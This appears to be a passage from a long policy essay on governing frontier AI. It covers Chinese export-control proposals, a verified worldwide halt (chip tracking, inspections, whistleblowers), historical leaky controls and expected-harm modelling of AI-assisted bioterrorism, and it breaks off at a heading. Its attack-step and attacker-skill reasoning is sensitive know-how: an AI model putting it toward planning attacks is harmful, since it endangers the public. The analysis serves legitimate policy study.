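The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended talks with Chinese authorities about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the government's wish to protect Chinese ones.

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that China bans or licenses. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

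- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as overall performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test, since the largest took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Four have met the second since mid-2024, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. That condition would narrow the rule considerably.

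The draft would also ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry fears that non-state actors could obtain such technology and harm both China and everyone else; ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces its answers in full. Hendrycks et al. give much the same reason for their nonproliferation scheme.

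Yet the ministry also promises automatic licences for open-sourcing, with approval more or less on filing, and exempts technology that is already public. Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, and ChinaTalk knows of no precedent for requiring this while a draft is still open for comment. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The Chinese state now has a check before publication, which is the right place for one, but it is letting models through.

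The tests are also a poor way to identify dangerous models. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and officials who guard trade secrets may approve a model that has little commercial value but is good at explaining how to grow a virus. GLM-5.3 was among the best open models at hacking, but none of Z.ai's models has 2 trillion parameters, so only the top-ten test could cover it. A developer could also design its next model to stay just under the size limit. And because public technology is exempt, the draft gives companies a reason to release large models before it becomes final.

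The outcome was still open in early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's note of 20 November, describes the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal.

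Companies moved sooner. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. If the developers removed those abilities instead of training the models to refuse, an attacker who strips out the safeguards will recover less hacking ability.

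Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to obedience, caution or business interests. Webster attributes Alibaba's earlier decision to keep one Qwen model closed to its interest in selling cloud services, and the company later went back to publishing. Even so, by December 2026 the claim that China would not restrain its developers was out of date. Beijing seems willing to restrain them when it sees a danger to China, and has not yet decided that open release is one.

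### A lead that is never long enough

The American obstacle is at least as large. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and he has vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Most of the leading developers are American, so for the US government, refusing to slow down is a choice. For a French or Chinese minister who wants a pause, that refusal is a political obstacle, of the same kind that Americans see in Beijing.

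Trump did not say that slowing down was impossible. People in Washington who do say so usually point to China. Amodei gave the most careful version of this argument in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes. He argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead, because beyond that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants to widen the lead with policies such as export controls.

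On a visit to Washington, Qian heard the same view from several people and asked them how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the demand for a bigger lead comes more from anxiety than from measured capability, and that "get ahead first" can block regulation forever if nobody specifies how large the lead must be.

On this account, much of that anxiety comes from mistaking resources for results. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, despite worries that they are returning home. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Its supposed advantage in data also looks doubtful, since only about 1.1%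 of web content is in Chinese and companies in both countries train largely on the same internet.

These figures are evidence against the claim that China will soon overtake the United States. A defense planner could still worry about a secret project, since low public scores can't rule one out. But that worry would remain however large the lead, so it is a better reason for verification than for developing AI faster.

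Amodei's limit is also more useful than his listeners took it to be. If Chinese models trail by four to seven months, the United States could slow down by a few months without falling behind, and defenders could use the time. It would then have to rebuild its lead before slowing down again. A politician who says a twelve-month lead would be enough to justify slowing down has set a political condition that others can check. If a politician refuses to name any figure, the real obstacle is their opposition to slowing down, not China's position.

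### How a prediction of infeasibility comes true

Suppose the American and Chinese governments are each deciding whether to stop their companies from publishing models that help novices make pathogens. Let b be what a government gains if both act, c what it loses by acting alone, and t what it gains by carrying on while the other acts, all compared with a world in which neither does. If it thinks the other will act with probability p, it does better by acting when pb − (1 − p)c is greater than pt. Provided that b is greater than t, this means

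p > c / (b + c − t).

With b = 10, c = 4 and t = 4, the threshold is 40%. If experts convince both governments that the chance of cooperation is 30%, neither acts, and the experts turn out to be right. If they had said 50% about the same technology, both governments would have acted, and their estimate would have looked too low.

But this works only if a government gains more from joint restraint (b) than from cheating on its rival (t). If t is as large as b, it will carry on regardless of what it expects its rival to do. That may describe a race to build the most powerful military AI. It fits pathogens much less well, because a virus released by terrorists would reach both countries, whoever published the model. So pessimism about joint restraint may be correct for the military race, but it may be doing real damage in the case of pathogens.

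A prediction that control is infeasible can also come true slowly, through neglect. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that without significant effort now, governments will find it hard to halt AI later even if they want to. They argue that every delay makes it harder to track chips across the world.

The pace of chip sales makes this partly true. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all computing power will always be less than a year old, so a register of new chips alone would cover most of the total within a year of starting. But waiting another year would raise the unregistered total from 20 million H100-equivalents, the amount sold by the end of 2025, to 50 million, and a covert project needs only a small fraction of either amount. Officials who postpone tracking because they think it is pointless make it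 harder for their successors.

A government may nonetheless be right not to act alone. If only the United States banned the publication of capable models, attackers would download slightly less capable Chinese ones, while American researchers and companies that rely on open weights would bear most of the burden. Amodei's argument about a slowdown has the same structure, and both are legitimate reasons not to act alone.

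But a government that refuses to act alone still has options. Congress could pass a limit that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent. Either government could train inspectors and build testing institutes without restricting any companies, which would make the other's promises easier to check. The United States can also act by itself on capabilities that only American companies have, as is usually the case for some months after a new model appears, and the control will hold until someone else catches up.

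### What a verified halt would require

The most demanding form of central control is a worldwide halt that rival governments can verify. Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI listed 35 measures that such a halt might use and judged whether the technology for each was ready. They call their ratings preliminary.

| Task | No technical hurdle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
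| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting and monitoring data centers | Gathering chips into a few declared sites | Location tracking built into chips |
| Controlling manufacture | Watching for new chip factories, verifiably shutting existing ones | Restricting equipment, inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitoring use | Setting compute thresholds, monitoring whole data centers | Setting capability thresholds, choosing which sites to monitor, chips that can run models but not train them | Controls built into chips, monitoring by software, limits on consumer computers |
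| Watching developers | Mandatory reporting, outside tests, espionage, whistleblowers | Safety inspections, resident auditors | Automated auditors |
| Preventing spread | Access for selected users, limits on open release | Protecting weights and secret methods | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist retraining |
| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers, training models to refuse such work | Defining and banning dangerous research, monitoring researchers | None |

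By this count 15 of the 35 measures face no technical hurdle, 12 need significant work and 8 have no working prototype. The ratings date from July 2025, and Nvidia's location software suggests that chip tracking has since advanced. MIRI's staff write that most of the plans they examined depend on measures that are far from ready, even though MIRI favours a halt and they might be tempted to make one look easy.

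Not every plan requires everything in the table. Under the simplest one, governments would halt production of new AI chips and leave most existing ones alone. The chips are made in dozens of advanced factories, which are expensive, fragile and hard to hide, so rival governments could check compliance without trusting each other. Barnett and colleagues suggest that this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without further measures.

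That looks optimistic. By the arithmetic used earlier for smuggled chips, about one in eighteen of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could complete a late-2026 frontier training run in 90 days. Better algorithms would keep increasing what those chips could train. Halting chip production would slow the growth of training runs, but a long pause would also need limits on existing chips and on research.

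Research is the hardest part to police. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough to monitor. In what he calls a speculative guess, effort on such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if governments made it a crime. A rogue academic would then progress slowly, and a company like OpenAI would mostly obey. The main difficulty is a state that runs a secret laboratory with its own chips.

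He relies most on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers against such a state. He would offer whistleblowers asylum for their families and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also review the code of every large training run on declared chips, so that a secret laboratory couldn't borrow a big cluster to scale up what it had discovered on a small one. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for searching suspicious sites. Its members can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

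Much less demanding controls need only a few of the items in the table. To keep the weights of a pathogen-capable model unpublished, a government needs a test before release and the authority to block it, and MIRI lists both outside tests and limits on open release as technically ready. Showing that today's governments can't carry out a full halt therefore doesn't show whether they could delay publication of one kind of model for two years.

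Even the halt may be more feasible now than later, because a secret laboratory today has to recruit scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research within several years, and a laboratory that ran copies of a model instead of hiring researchers would need only chips, electricity and somewhere to hide them.

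## What leaky controls achieved in past cases

Smugglers already get chips past customs and rivals copy closed models, so any control on AI will leak. Governments have run leaky controls before, on nuclear weapons, encryption software and the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Three cases are too few to show how often such controls succeed, but one success is enough to show that a leaky control can be useful.

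### Nuclear weapons

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy feared that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, up from four, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, counts nine nuclear-armed countries today in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A tenth country, South Africa, built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

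The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine does not measure what controls achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to describe a frightening future, and he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". The dozens of countries that have the money and skill to build a bomb but have not built one are better evidence that something held countries back. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point.

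Nuclear controls target enriched uranium and plutonium, with the plants that make them as the chokepoint. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors know which activities to look for. The Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites.

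The worst leak came from A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, his network offered Iran, Libya and North Korea centrifuge designs, centrifuges, whole enrichment plants and a weapon design. It evaded export controls for almost two decades. openDemocracy reports that Iranian officials paid about $3 million for designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987 and then struggled to build centrifuges from them. They got the basis of the enrichment plant at Natanz only after 1993, when they bought machines and parts. Libya bought a nearly complete enrichment system and gave up its programme in 2003. Of the three customers, only North Korea has nuclear weapons.

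Inspections also missed violations. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that is enough for a bomb. Experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA responded by checking for hidden sites as well as declared ones, but it still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

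Researchers disagree about how much the treaty itself contributed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. In one of the more careful studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing a bomb in any given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those rates held for twenty years, about 75% of non-members and 20% of members would pursue a bomb at some point.

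But countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb signs readily, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Matching corrects only for motives that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb hides it. Hidden motives would have to be very strong to reverse the result, but they could easily shrink the estimated effect.

Historians increasingly credit American pressure with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, writes that newer research has undermined the older view that a "grand bargain" between nuclear and non-nuclear states held proliferation back. The newer work stresses how far the United States went to stop friends as well as enemies. His earlier *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) lists the tools: treaties, norms, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions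 and preventive military action. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* goes further, arguing that American power did far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most allies stopped short of a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, and Israel built one when it was unsure of American support.

Even if that is right, inspectors helped governments decide where to apply the pressure. Outsiders knew little about Iran's secret programme until it was exposed, and IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described much of it in detail. So the treaty and American power probably made each other more effective, which is one reason nobody has managed to separate their effects.

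Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took sanctions, decades of inspections, and air strikes on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. The regime is also weakening. SIPRI notes that in May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended a review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government classed encryption products as munitions and reviewed them before licensing their export. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, explains that products above a certain strength failed the review unless they reserved a key for authorised requests.

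Controls on cryptography worked tolerably at first. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) tried and failed to stop public funding of cryptography research. It then began talking to academics, who accepted a limited security review. That consensus collapsed as banks, shops and hospitals moved online and needed encryption themselves.

Encryption software leaked easily because its code was text. Programmers published source code, and protesters printed one algorithm's code on T-shirts. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. First Amendment cases such as *Bernstein*, along with new legislation, weakened enforcement, and by about 2000 most of the restrictions were gone.

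Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who may have been the people the agencies feared most, got it anyway. If the aim was to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable for a few more years, the controls probably had some success, but they had little against spies or serious criminals.

Meanwhile, the export controls slowed Americans' adoption of encryption, which left their own systems less secure, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these outlived the controls. In 2023 researchers found flaws in a radio standard used by public safety organisations, and Vermeer links these flaws to the same practice. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that leaky controls are worse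 than useless, because the controls mostly stopped customers nobody had wanted to stop.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

In the 1990s illegal laboratories made methamphetamine from ephedrine, a chemical found in some medicines, and got much of the ephedrine from legal distributors. Congress had recently made it easier to close a distributor without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for the national market.

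Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among arrestees by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

Suppliers adapted quickly, and the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months. If admissions rose back at a steady rate, the closures prevented about as many as hospitals would normally see in four and a half months. *The War on Drugs* (2009), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the study's conclusion that this was "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug.

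The DEA could repeat the effect only by finding the new suppliers. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* describes a second interruption in 1998 and 1999 and claims that crime fell both times. Dobkin and Nicosia's measurements, which are better evidence at least for 1995, contradict the claim about crime.

States later restricted medicines that contain ingredients used to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Use of the drug need not have fallen as much, because large producers elsewhere could replace the small ones. Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds no clear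 drop in poisonings after regulation there, but it does find that organised crime and foreign groups became more involved. The study doesn't prove that regulation caused this change, though driving out amateurs would plausibly favour professionals.

### What AI has in common with each

The closest comparison depends on which part of AI a government wants to control.

| Controlled item | Closest past case | What they share | Where the comparison fails |
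|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Encryption source code | Anyone can copy it at almost no cost | Large models still need expensive hardware to run |
| Chips for large training runs | Enrichment plants | Few makers, bulky equipment | Chips have countless peaceful uses, and a given ability needs fewer of them each year |
| Accounts on closed models | Ephedrine | Buyers find a new supplier when one closes | A provider can see every request |
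| Weights not yet published | None of the three | | |

In the last row, secrecy protects model weights, which are as easy to copy as encryption code but as hard to produce as enriched uranium. In the 1990s a competent programmer could write strong encryption from published research, so withholding one company's product achieved little. Very few companies can train a frontier model, so withholding their weights keeps the ability scarce until a rival catches up. But someone who downloads weights has the finished product, whereas Iran spent six years failing to turn Khan's designs into centrifuges.

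The ephedrine case resembles what happened after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses against distillation, when Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. Chip smugglers likewise move to another country when one route closes. Officials who close one supplier and stop there should therefore expect supply to recover within months. If they keep closing suppliers, they may keep the price high for longer, but larger and better organised buyers may gain an advantage.

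Another precedent in Vermeer's report more closely resembles an agreement among developers not to publish. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under restrictions. The halt controlled knowledge rather than a material, and it held because few people could do the work and they shared the same worry.

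A later norm in the same field failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. He had violated Chinese regulations and ignored his peers' warnings, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Other researchers knew and did not stop him. His act affected a few children and did not enable anyone else to repeat it, but a developer who broke an agreement not to release model weights would make the model available to everyone. Such an agreement therefore has to hold much more firmly than the one on DNA.

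### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary, rejects the nuclear comparison on three grounds. AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. A country's first bomb transforms its position at once, but AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. And governments can't withhold any AI input the way they can withhold plutonium, because smugglers get around chip controls and today's few leading chipmakers may not stay dominant. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

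Klyman and Piliero add that nothing separates peaceful from harmful AI as clearly as the level of enrichment separates uranium for power stations from uranium for bombs. The same AI system could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise another objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but dangerous digital technologies will keep arriving. If each one justifies extraordinary powers, they argue, the state permanently gains control over what people may build and publish. Their preferred precedent is software that finds flaws automatically, for instance by feeding programs unexpected inputs. It has outperformed humans for years and anyone can download it, yet defenders benefited most because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders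 could. They admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The precedent is least reassuring where nobody fixes the flaws, as in a water plant running unpatched software.

The best reply is that these critics give the scarcity of uranium too much credit. Dozens of countries could have made bomb material, and Khan sold some of them the equipment. But a bomb programme needed enrichment plants, which made it slow and conspicuous, so other governments had time to respond with inspections, sanctions, threats and promises of protection. Frontier training runs are conspicuous too, so governments know whom to press. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments built the nuclear regime from the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

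AI's gradual gains in usefulness also matter less for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as helping with a known virus. Delaying a novice's access to that help is more like delaying a country's first nuclear bomb than like keeping a rival's army slightly behind.

The critics concede much of this. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that export controls provide "a window of time" and asks what governments should do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about tests before release. These critics oppose a regime meant to lock AI down permanently, and they are probably right to do so.

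The reply is also weaker for individuals than for states. Washington could promise to defend South Korea or threaten to cut off its aid, but it has no comparable leverage over a terrorist. It can press only the governments and companies that might supply him. It also has less time to do so, because a developer can upload a model's weights in an afternoon. Iran had been buying from Khan's network for about a decade before inspectors described its programme in detail, and it still had no bomb.

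## Calculating expected harm when controls leak

After American drug officials closed two ephedrine suppliers in 1995, methamphetamine remained available, but fewer users came to hospitals for over a year. Whether such a partial success is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm we expect with and without the control. A small model is enough to compare the two. Its numbers are illustrative unless the text names a published estimate, so they show how leaks affect harm but don't measure how dangerous AI is.

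### Expected attacks, and the chance of at least one

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

L = N × a × s

where N is the number of people or groups with access to the capability, a is the average number of attacks each one attempts in a year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 3,000 actors have access, each attempts one attack every ten years on average, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, then L = 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3.

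Expected harm in a year is L × H, where H is the harm each successful attack does. Central control mainly reduces N, while hardening acts on the other factors. Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways it does so. "Avoidance", such as a credible threat of punishment, reduces a. "Defence", such as tools that warn staff about suspicious emails, reduces s. "Remedy", such as a power company's spare equipment and repair plans, reduces H but not L.

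L is an average, so some years will have more attacks and some fewer. Suppose that attacks happen independently of each other and are equally likely at any time. Divide the year into n short intervals, each with a chance L/n of an attack. The chance of no attack all year is (1 − L/n) to the power n, which approaches exp(−L) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

1 − exp(−L).

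For L = 3 that is 95%.

A control has a leak fraction q, the share of the harm that remains when the control is in force. If all attacks do similar damage, the control reduces L to qL. The table shows the result for q = 0.3.

| Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average wait between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30, falling to 9 | Almost 100% before and after | 12 days, rising to 41 days |
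| 3, falling to 0.9 | 95%, falling to 59% | 4 months, rising to 13 months |
| 0.1, falling to 0.03 | 9.5%, falling to 3% | 10 years, rising to 33 years |

The control prevents 70% of expected attacks in every row. Someone who looked only at the yearly chance of an attack would call it useless in the first row, where it prevents 21 attacks a year, and very effective in the last, where it prevents about one attack every 14 years.

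Counting attacks makes sense when each one does separate damage. The tenth hospital to lose its computers to ransomware has different patients from the first, so preventing 21 such attacks is a large benefit even if others are certain. The chance of at least one attack is the better measure when the first success does most of the damage. If somebody releases a virus that spreads worldwide, a second release of the same virus a month later adds little. Toner accepts that even a single attack could be catastrophic, which is a reason to use the second measure for the worst attacks.

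The chance of an attack also depends on the length of the period. With L = 0.1, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 63% without the control and 26% with it. Over a century, it is 95% even with the control. If the threat never changes, a leaky control will almost certainly fail eventually, so it is infeasible if the goal is to prevent every attack forever. But it also makes the average wait for an attack more than three times as long, and defenders may be able to use the extra years.

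Attacks often differ greatly in the damage they do. The paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, which found that each tenfold rise in deaths made an attack about a third as likely. If that pattern held up to a maximum of 10 million deaths, only about three attacks in a thousand would kill more than 100,000 people, but they would account for about nine-tenths of the expected deaths. A control could therefore stop 99% of attacks and still fail to prevent most of the harm if it missed the deadliest ones.

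### Published estimates for one kind of attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a calculation of this kind for one narrow threat, a lone individual or very small group that makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti works at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to try;
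- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share who could also get past practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release would become an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths;
- the number of deaths if it did.

The first three factors together give N, and the others correspond to a, s and H. He based his values on past terrorist plots, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. He estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus today and that the chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15% a year.

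Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and also helps them plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of security experts. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. He assumes that about 0.06 in a million capable graduates would do so in a given year, compared with 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

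Suppose a control prevented 70% of the risk that AI adds. The yearly chance would fall from 1.05% to 0.15% + 0.3 × 0.9%, or 0.42%, which is 40% of the chance without controls. The leak fraction is therefore 0.4 rather than 0.3, because controls on AI don't reduce the 0.15% risk from people who could already make the virus.

The result depends heavily on how many of the newly capable people would want to attack. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the sceptical blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with omnicidal motives grows thousands or millions of times larger. On Righetti's numbers, the pool and the danger grow much less. A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, takes the opposite view to Righetti on motives. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical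 limits and claims that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, Righetti's value for a is too low, and keeping AI help scarce prevents more harm than he estimates.

Past attacks can't settle this, partly because there are few of them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* calls the record relatively meagre, with 107 bioterrorist incidents in the database it uses as of 2017. The attackers also had no AI system that could coach them through laboratory work, so their behaviour is a weak guide to what people would attempt with one.

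Righetti's ranges are therefore very wide. His 90% interval for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help. His estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year with AI help, and theirs rises from 2,000 to 8,000.

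His figures for deaths are medians from thousands of simulations, but a calculation of expected harm needs the mean. Because the distribution is so lopsided, the mean is well above the median, and about four times as high if the distribution is roughly lognormal, as his ranges suggest. The difference comes from rare, enormous epidemics, the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a simpler estimate three years earlier. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he assumes that once scientists publicly identify a virus as able to cause a pandemic, the chance that somebody deliberately releases it is 1% a year. He calls that quite conservative, and thinks a second such virus would roughly double the risk. When he wrote, he knew of no credible public example of such a virus.

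Righetti also puts the chance of an attempted release at about 1% a year, but thinks only about one release in five would become an epidemic, largely because nobody knows whether any published virus would spread or whether an attacker would choose the right one. If scientists had already answered both questions for the attacker, only Righetti's 80% chance that the virus takes off would remain, making the risk of an epidemic 0.8% a year. The two estimates nearly agree for that case, but this is only mildly reassuring, since both rest on judgements about people who have not yet acted.

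### Leaks that let the most dangerous people through

A control rarely stops every kind of attacker equally well. Suppose that 95% of the actors who want to misuse a capability are unskilled and cause 30% of the harm, while the skilled 5% cause the other 70%. A control stops 90% of the unskilled actors and 20% of the skilled ones. It stops

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5%

of the actors, but prevents only

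0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%

of the harm. Its leak fraction is therefore 59%, although an official who counted blocked accounts would report a success rate of over 86%. Even a perfect barrier against the unskilled would prevent only 30% of the harm. A different control that stopped 20% of the unskilled and 60% of the skilled would turn away just 22% of actors and prevent 48% of the harm.

The example assumes that skilled attackers do most of the damage. Whether this holds depends on how many difficult steps an attack involves. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a sequence of steps that an actor must complete. It assumes that there are few powerful actors and many weak ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power. Under these assumptions, powerful actors are the more likely source of an attack, but weak actors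 can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls.

Suppose there are ten powerful actors, each with a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack, and 10,000 weak ones, each with a 20% chance. If an attack takes six steps and every actor tries once, the powerful actors succeed about 5.3 times on average and the weak ones 0.6 times. If it takes three steps, the powerful actors succeed 7.3 times and the weak ones 80 times. A control that stopped only weak actors could therefore prevent about a tenth of the successful six-step attacks and more than nine-tenths of the successful three-step attacks.

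AI could shorten the chain by taking over some of the steps. Yet Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. If growing a virus is the hardest step, a model that only helps with planning adds little danger, so withholding it prevents little harm. In a reply to them, Montague (2023) argues that making a highly consequential biological weapon would require a research programme with a large footprint, which intelligence agencies should look for. He says Sandberg and Nelson argue that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together make up most of the danger, but their abstract supports this only for cases where few steps remain.

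Multiplying Righetti's central values gives a rough estimate that biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today. If AI could coach people through the work and help them plan, the biologists' share would fall to about a fifth, and people without such doctorates would account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk. A control that stops only beginners could therefore prevent most of the harm that AI adds to this threat. The 30% in the earlier example fits hacking better, because experienced criminal groups already do a great deal of damage there.

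The same distinction applies to DNA screening, which Esvelt thinks could cut unauthorised access to dangerous viruses more than a hundredfold if every company used it. He says it would block lone attackers, who depend on buying DNA, but not well-resourced ones. A hundredfold drop in the number of people with access would therefore reduce harm by less than a hundredfold.

Controls can also stop people by making an attack take longer. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers willing to spend at least a month on making a virus, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. If losing access to an AI coach stretched the work from one month to three, about two-thirds of them would give up. These rates are very uncertain, because he based them partly on bomb plots and mass shootings and checked them against data on dieting and gym membership. Harm would probably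 fall by less than two-thirds, since the people who persist are also the most likely to succeed.

All these estimates concern individuals or small groups. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the chain model. They object that AI companies focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist", leaving states and terrorist groups under-examined. A leak fraction estimated for lone attackers is probably too low for states and terrorist groups, since they can hire people to do the hard steps.

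### What a delay is worth

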